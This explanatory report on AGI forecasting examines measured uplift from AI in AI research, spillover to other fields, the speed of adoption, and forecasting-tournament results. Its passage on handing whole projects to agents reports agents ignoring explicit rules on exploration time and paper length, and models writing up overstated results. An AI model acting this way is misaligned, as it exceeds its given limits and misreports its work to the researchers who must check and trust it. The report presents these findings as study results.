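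Cunningham and colleagues describe a milder disappointment, the "growth spurt", in which AI may greatly improve some parts of a system but hardly help with others. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, for instance, AI can at most double its efficiency. A company's progress could speed up sharply while AI makes such gains, then slow down again. A few months of unusually fast progress would therefore be weaker evidence for an explosion than they might appear.

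### Whether the skill would spread to other fields

AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be mediocre at law or nursing. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these abilities narrow, and call those that matter to the rest of the economy broad. If algorithms improved ten times as fast but each improvement added only a tenth as much to broad abilities, AI would get better at other jobs no faster than before. Mathematics and programming would probably benefit early because their results are easy to check.

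Some participants at the CSET workshop thought it obvious that an AI able to do all of AI research could do most other things. Others expected each field to need its own expensive data, which is the last-mile argument again. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to sample efficiency and partly to how much progress in a field depends on trial and error. Even a team of top experts can't solve most problems in biology without running one experiment after another, though simulation and automated laboratories might speed up the process.

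The case for spillover is stronger if AI automates research completely. It would then have to choose research directions and recognise misleading results, which are among the things AI does worst and require judgement similar to that needed in other professions. An AI that did both well would already have overcome one of the main obstacles to AGI. But if the acceleration came mostly from checkable work, such as making training code faster, AI would need much less of this judgement, and the obstacle might remain.

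Results from 2026 fit partial spillover. AI improved most in mathematics and programming, but it also improved greatly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Developers may have trained models directly for that kind of work, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from general ability. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether models become more sample-efficient as companies automate more of their research. If they do, Kokotajlo's expectation that AI's present limitations will "melt away" becomes much more plausible.

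Spillover can divide forecasters who agree completely about the loop. In the earlier illustration, a forecaster with 55% on a software intelligence explosion and 95% on AI then outclassing every human expert before 2029 ended up at 55% overall. If that forecaster gave only 50% to the skill spreading so widely in time, the overall chance would be

0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30.

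## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI companies already use AI to build better AI, so forecasters can check part of the argument about automated research against what is happening now. Researchers call the factor by which AI speeds up work "uplift". Published figures range from a slowdown, with tasks taking 19% longer with AI, to a 12-fold speedup that staff estimated for their own work. Much of that range comes from people measuring different things.

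### Code, tasks, projects and overall progress

People often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the speed of a single task, the speed of a whole project, and the pace at which AI improves. These can differ widely. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI writes 90% of the code and coding goes three times as fast, the project still takes 80 hours, so it is only 1.25 times as fast.

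If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, which here means a 12% increase. If better algorithms account for half of models' improvement and larger training runs account for the rest, models improve only 6% faster overall.

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of the four measures to report and the least informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure that AI generates 50% of its new code. In May, Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI. Neither claim shows how long the work would have taken without AI, or whether anyone would have done it.

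### Randomised trials with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI's effect on task speed, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

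The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, since the developers used older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what they believed and what happened matters more, because many later estimates of uplift rely on people's beliefs. METR (2025) also ran an agent by itself on a few of the tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

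A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the original trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Those savings are equivalent to working about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include zero effect.

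METR thinks both figures are probably too low. It paid $50 an hour, down from $150, and many developers wouldn't do half their work without AI at that rate. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. This could hide a very large speedup, and the problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. For example, if a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI speeds up by 4% and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours, AI lets them finish the whole list about twice as fast. But if they hold back the long task, the trial will measure a speedup of only 1.04 times.

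### Handing over a whole project

Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that researchers will delegate entire projects to agents and judge the results. The tests described earlier, on the two unpublished papers and the training technique, were close to direct trials of this.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering. The original authors gave one of the two rejected papers three out of four for originality, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main reason for the failure. The agents ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length, and they stopped with hours left even though the papers didn't meet the agents' own standard. Experts need days to judge work like this, so delegating these two projects would have slowed the researchers down.

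The human-developed technique in Epoch AI's test was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model using its own previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, which adds to the work of delegating research because someone has to check them. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the technique.

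Companies have stronger models in-house. These few tests also measured full delegation, while most researchers make the judgement calls themselves and delegate the rest. Agents can already beat experts at improving a fixed metric, such as the training time of a GPT-2-sized model. A researcher who picks the goals well could gain a lot from an agent that would fail if it worked alone.

### What staff and companies report

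Most estimates of project speed come from asking people. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because AI might let a researcher build an interactive dashboard ten times as fast, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording.

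Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could review public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may well have been more likely to reply.

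Anthropic's staff have reported much faster growth, with their average estimate for coding rising from 1.25 times to 4 times in about seven months. By November, staff were informally reporting around 12 times with internal models. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that staff may be counting low-value tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. It also describes current uplift as a question that is unusually easy to investigate and could change people's forecasts. Its author would shorten their timeline substantially if uplift turned out much higher than they expect, and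 guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it turned out much lower.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that its heaviest users go through more than $7,000 of tokens a day (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). These figures measure effort, so they include days that agents spend on dead ends. In July OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the smaller model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Companies choose which successes to publicise, so METR (2026) warns against generalising from such cases.

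Even if staff exaggerate the gain from AI (uplift minus one), their answers can still show how fast it is growing, as long as they always exaggerate by the same factor. In August, Lifland and colleagues used this idea to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, assuming that the gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in the middle of 2028.

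### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models "around twice" as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

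The figure is sensitive to how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR says this lower number may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Unreleased models also affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

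*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

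If Anthropic's public estimate in August of how much AI was speeding up its progress was wrong, it was too low rather than exaggerated. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic had some reason to prefer a figure below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold.

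### What a doubling implies for researchers

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much by working backwards from progress to labour. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, so under the square-root assumption, AI must make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

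The table applies the assumptions of the 100-hour example to the range of METR's results, leaving out Cotra's last step.

| Overall progress, relative to before | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report. The agreement is some evidence for both numbers, but METR's range in the table is compatible with almost any uplift people have claimed. A tenfold uplift would also help more than having ten times the staff, because each researcher would do ten days of work in one, with no extra colleagues to coordinate.

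### Why the estimate moved a forecast to 2027

METR judges that Anthropic's progress is "about twice" as fast as it was, and that AI accounts for "perhaps 80%" of the increase. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Two ways of applying the 80% give similar results. Treating it as four fifths of a doubling gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and adding four fifths of the extra speed to the original speed gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

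This moves their forecast in two ways. First, if progress continues at the new rate, models reach any given level sooner, even without further acceleration. One of their simplest methods extends in a straight line the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its ability to choose good experiments) and projects a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Second, the estimate suggests that AI has automated more research than they had thought, so the feedback from better AI to faster research would start from a higher level.

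Their full model includes that feedback. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. When they keep only the simulated histories that match the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. That date moves later if the histories must also match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, since that implies slower growth. Extrapolating from staff's reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028.

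The February date deserves little weight. When a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then seems to happen, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose that METR's finding is ten times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as if it is lower. Someone who gave a speed-up that large a 4% chance beforehand should then raise it to about 29%, but filtering the histories treats it as certain. Lifland and colleagues list ways the model might have gone wrong and don't simply adopt its answer.

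The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 matters even more. Taking 80% of the lower acceleration in the same way gives 1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so that result would hardly have surprised him. The METR staff who saw the redacted evidence mostly settled on about two, which is a good reason to favour the higher figure but a much weaker reason to move a forecast by a year.

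### Better measurements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. These include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it allocates compute, and how much of its research spending goes to capital. They think the metrics work best in combination. For example, if researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over their old tasks, the way they divide their time should change, but headcount should not fall. If AI is replacing researchers outright, headcount should eventually fall as spending on compute rises. For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published only as industry-wide totals.

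METR suggests that companies ask managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, since managers may answer more accurately than the people doing the work. METR would also like to take AI away from randomly chosen survey respondents for a month to see what they would really give up to keep it. An AI company could do the same with whole research teams and compare their results. That would come closest to measuring project speed directly, but a company that believes in a tenfold uplift would expect to lose most of a month's work from each team without AI.

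### Which picture the evidence favours

The whole-project tests and METR's doubling can both be true. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold labour uplift requires AI to have taken over at least 90% of the work that used to fill researchers' time. An agent could do that while remaining bad at choosing directions and recognising dead ends, if those tasks took up less than a tenth of the hours. This is close to the Amdahl picture, in which AI does the hands-on work and human judgement limits how fast research goes. That picture best describes late 2026, though the expanding pie fits nearly as well because nobody has published the timesheets needed to tell the two apart.

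An explosion would pass through the same stage, so this is only weak evidence against one. In an explosion the pace should keep rising, but METR's figure of 1.9 can't show whether it rose within the past year, because it compares two average rates. If ideas are getting harder to find, even keeping the pace steady at double requires more and more help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A fizzle has the least support so far, as expected at this stage, because it would also begin with a speed-up.

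## How the speed of adoption bears on the date

Anthropic can use its models to build better ones even if no one else finds a use for them. Some AGI forecasts therefore depend little on how quickly people adopt AI, but others depend on it heavily.

### When adoption is a crux

The speed of adoption directly affects the date if the milestone is economic, such as AI doing half of today's paid work. Two forecasters who both expect AI to be capable of nearly all office work by 2030 could put that milestone at 2033 and 2060, only because they disagree about how fast companies will adopt it.

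The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires someone to sell the system within a price limit, but doesn't require anyone to buy it. Slow adoption could still delay the date a little, because panelists who rarely saw the system doing whole jobs might take longer to agree that it could do them.

If the milestone is defined only by what AI can do, adoption affects the date only by helping AI improve. Revenue from sales pays for chips, and real use gives developers data and gives AI practice. A forecaster who thinks AI companies can get enough of these without wide adoption could keep the same AGI date even after learning that hospitals will take 30 years to adopt AI.

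In the earlier illustration, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute took 3.7 years with compute growing fourfold a year. If disappointing sales cut that growth to twofold, the same increase would take 5.1 years. Weak sales could delay AGI by decades only if they stopped compute growth altogether and algorithmic progress depended on that growth, as Erdil thinks it does.

### From a new method to reorganised work

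Most of the case for slow adoption comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper distinguishes invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which adoption rises). Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same name list adaptation as the last stage, and give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

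| Stage | Example | Measured by | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Uplift studies | Last-mile problems, and the gap between being capable and being reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

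Their main historical example is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that it hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Steam engines had driven factory machines through long shafts and belts, so owners had arranged the machines around the shafts. Replacing just the engine with an electric motor gained them little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the flow of production, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Industries had to learn how to do this by experiment.

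Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI adoption to take decades too. Companies need experience with users to improve a product, but most users wait until the product is good. This process took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution is often justified. Epic's sepsis tool, which failed in hospitals, used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which depends on the doctor already suspecting an infection.

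The newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing delays, because earlier software had already made them fast. The remaining bottlenecks tend to be constraints such as regulation. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

They also think the work AGI must be able to do will change, because when AI automates a task, the task gets cheap and people move on to other work. Suppose that by 2035 AI can do everything office workers did in 2026. AGI has arrived if the definition refers to the jobs of 2026, but perhaps not if it refers to whatever people are paid to do in 2035. A forecaster who uses the second definition could keep moving their date later even if they had predicted the technology correctly.

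Most of this argument concerns the economic milestone. Kapoor and Narayanan say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so someone could accept nearly all of it and still expect a laboratory to have AGI in 2027. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they knew how to get much out of them, so the electricity example shows a delay in using a technology much more clearly than a delay in inventing one. Only the claim that AGI itself requires feedback from the world implies that slow adoption would delay a capability milestone by decades.

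Baily, Byrne and colleagues ask in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) whether AI will be more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo kept leading to new products and new ways of organising work. The microscope improved research. If AI is mainly like the dynamo, most of its effect will come only after millions of organisations change. If it is mainly like the microscope, it needs far fewer users to have its effect, and for short-timeline forecasters the important ones are researchers at a few AI companies.

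### The AI Futures Project's reply

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Kapoor and Narayanan look instead at the most cautious ones. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed meetings, a large contract, IT specialists and training sessions, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type in the treatment plan. The reply calls AI "near-trivial to integrate" because it is general and in some ways resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

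Second Thoughts argues that people had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to the job. Adopters that move quickly, such as start-ups or firms in lightly regulated countries, might also take business from cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

Competition speeds up adoption more when AI gives firms a larger advantage. Suppose firms that use AI well have 5% of a market. If their sales grow 30% a year relative to their rivals', they need about 11 years to reach half the market. If their relative sales double every year, they need about four. Competition therefore shortens the delay greatly only if AI is already very good, and it doesn't shorten the delay in air traffic control, which has no competitors.

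The AI Futures Project's scenario doesn't require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. The adopters that matter most in it are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, and once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by having it help cut red tape. The project concedes that factories would take longer because companies would have to build robots and refit buildings.

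The reply is convincing for AI companies, whose staff already write most of their code through AI. It is much weaker for the wider economy, because asking a chatbot for advice is the easy part of adoption. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. None of these figures measures how often doctors changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer.

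### What the surveys count

Current surveys define adoption very differently. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks individuals, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the Census Bureau's figure for US businesses. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) covers companies' profits.

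| Who | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US individuals, Stanford Digital Economy Lab | 62% | Any use of generative AI, at home or at work |
| US employees, Gallup | 53% | Use at work at least a few times a year |
| US employees, Gallup | 16% | Use at work every day |
| US businesses, Census Bureau | About 25% | Use of AI by the business |
| Companies, McKinsey | 37% | Any effect on operating profit |

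The Census figure can be much lower than Gallup's even if both are correct. Most businesses are small, and the Census figure counts a shop with five employees as much as a bank with 50,000. Employees may also use AI without their managers knowing. Among computing and publishing firms, the Census figure is above 60%.

McKinsey's 37% hasn't risen despite a year of rapidly improving models, but the gains from AI could grow a lot without changing that share, because a company counts the same whether AI raised its profit by 0.1% or by 30%. Competition can also force companies to pass the gains on to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs with AI and then halves its prices, their customers are better off but no firm reports a higher profit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative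 AI beyond what they paid for it.

Surveys disagree about whether the use of generative AI at work is rising. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, one recent survey found that it had fallen, while Gallup and another team found that it was still rising towards 50%. Executives in seven countries expect modest growth. On net, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

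### Programmers' output

Software is probably the best place to look for large effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted). The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

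The 802 developers reached the target, but only in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the company announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer gained experience. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional changes were larger than earlier ones, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat.

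After strictly controlling for everything else that changed from month to month, He and colleagues put the effect of AI at about 1.5 times. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because conditions at the company were so favourable. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many changes, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review.

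The gains were largest in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in the oldest ones. This looks a lot like electrification, where a new factory could use a layout that an old one couldn't. But these developers learned to use the tools in months, which is a good reason to doubt that 40 years is a fixed timescale for new technologies.

A merged change is still several steps from a product that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many of the developer's contemporaries who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, relative to what it would otherwise have been.

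| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks in the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so one is a very poor replacement for the other. If human effort stayed fixed, unlimited AI output would raise the next stage's output by only 26% under the formula used earlier for research labour and compute, with equal weights.

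Developers have released more new apps on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, where AI could be making a bigger difference.

The two studies are fairly consistent. Both found that AI greatly increased the number of code changes. He and colleagues stopped counting at the merge, so their study doesn't cover the later stages, where Demirer and colleagues found that the increase shrank from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. Neither study supports a forecast that good coding agents will quickly transform the economy. But an AI that could also review the code, choose what to build and win customers would remove these bottlenecks, so a short-timeline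 forecaster can accept both results and expect them to go out of date.

### How the same figures look fast or slow

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and mentions that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. Coding agents spread even faster among programmers. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimates that 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them by February 2026, about a year after they became a distinct kind of tool.

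AI as Normal Technology answers that making a model available is different from getting people to use it. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Trying a chatbot is also weaker evidence of adoption than buying a personal computer was in the 1980s, because the chatbot is free and the computer cost a lot of money. ChatGPT's first 100 million users were mostly curious early adopters, and it apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

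Measured adoption falls most when hours are counted instead of users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by perhaps 0.1–0.9%. The productivity estimate assumes that people get about 25% more done in an hour with AI. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily, according to Gallup, each spend two hours of an eight-hour day with it, AI accounts for 4% of working hours and, on the same assumption, raises productivity by 1%. A workforce in which most employees use AI could therefore have become only about 1% more productive.

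*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the case for slow adoption rests on "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure". This is partly right, because one can always find a stricter definition that makes adoption look slow. But hours of use are clearly a better measure than number of users for understanding the economy. Both are poor measures for forecasting AGI, because even very heavy use of today's models shows little about whether the next ones will be able to do a whole job.

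### Adoption data that would move a forecast of ability

Revenue is the most useful figure so far, because it grows with what customers will pay for and also funds the next models. Lifland and colleagues use it in one of their three methods for forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch AI's capability index, which is currently rising about 15 points a year. They guess how much revenue a company would have by the time it built an Automated Coder, then work out when the index would reach the matching level. If they guessed 30 times today's revenue, the index would have to rise by 22 points, which would take about a year and a half. Even if that guess were ten times too low, the date would be only about a year later.

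The method assumes that the link between revenue and ability will last, which is doubtful. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. At that rate, a company earning $50 billion a year would be earning $5 trillion a year after two years, roughly a sixth of the US economy. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow soon, so they assume revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. They give revenue less weight than coding uplift because it is less clear how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. The method also leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and how much of its computing a company uses to serve customers. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three.

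If the index rose by another 15 points but revenue only doubled, benchmark scores would probably be overstating how useful the models had become, and forecasters who rely on the index should move their dates later. If spending on chips also fell, the loss of compute would be a second reason to move them later. If revenue grew rapidly while scores barely improved, that would mainly mean companies were catching up with what existing models can do, which matters for the economic milestone but much less for AGI.

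Data on how much help customers need to integrate AI would be even better evidence about whether it can adapt itself to a workplace. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on tasks like recommending how much pesticide to apply. AI companies could publish how many weeks of this help each new customer needs. If a 2025 model needed 20 weeks of help and a 2027 model needed two days at an equally complicated firm, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to shorten their estimates considerably. If every new firm still needed 20 weeks, that would be good evidence that AI can't yet learn a job by itself, though Kokotajlo would still want to know whether AI companies needed such help to automate their own research.

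Software could provide an earlier sign. Demirer et al. could repeat their study with the models of late 2026 to see whether releases had begun to catch up with code. He et al. could check whether the company they studied had started merging most changes without human review and still reversed as few as before. If so, AI would be taking over some of the judgement that now limits programmers' output, and a long-timeline forecaster who had cited the 30% figure should move their date earlier.

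## What happened when the two sides worked together

Forecasters who say in advance what evidence would change their predicted date have less room to dismiss that evidence when it arrives. Adversarial collaborations rely on this. People who disagree begin by showing that they can describe each other's views fairly. They then agree on what data would move each side towards the other, often with a neutral umpire to enforce the agreement, and examine the evidence together. The fullest attempt at this on AI so far is the 2023 project on AI risk by Rosenberg and colleagues, which grew out of a tournament the year before.

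### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

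*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of working together, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while AI experts gave a 9% chance.

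*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows what can cause much of such a gap. It feeds each group's forecasts into the same Epoch AI model, which estimates when transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.2–1.6 times |
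| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Every column uses the same model, so the 29-year gap between the first and last dates comes entirely from the inputs, which people can measure. Recent estimates of algorithmic progress run from about threefold to sixfold a year, well above both groups' ranges. The spending figures are harder to judge, since they cover growth up to 2050 and may allow for a later slowdown. Still, anyone who got 2065 from this model has good reason to move their date earlier. The superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel now forecast 2047, though for a different milestone.

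### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

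| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate. On the climate questions, specialists again expected faster progress than superforecasters, but they were less accurate. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The AI result therefore doesn't show that specialists are generally better at forecasting their own technology.

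Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This gives only weak support to people who forecast AGI by extending METR's time horizon, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views deserve more trust. It found no correlation between how accurately people forecast the near term and how worried they were about 2100.

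### The 2023 collaboration

For the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The results therefore bear only indirectly on when AGI will arrive, though dates turned out to be a large part of the disagreement.

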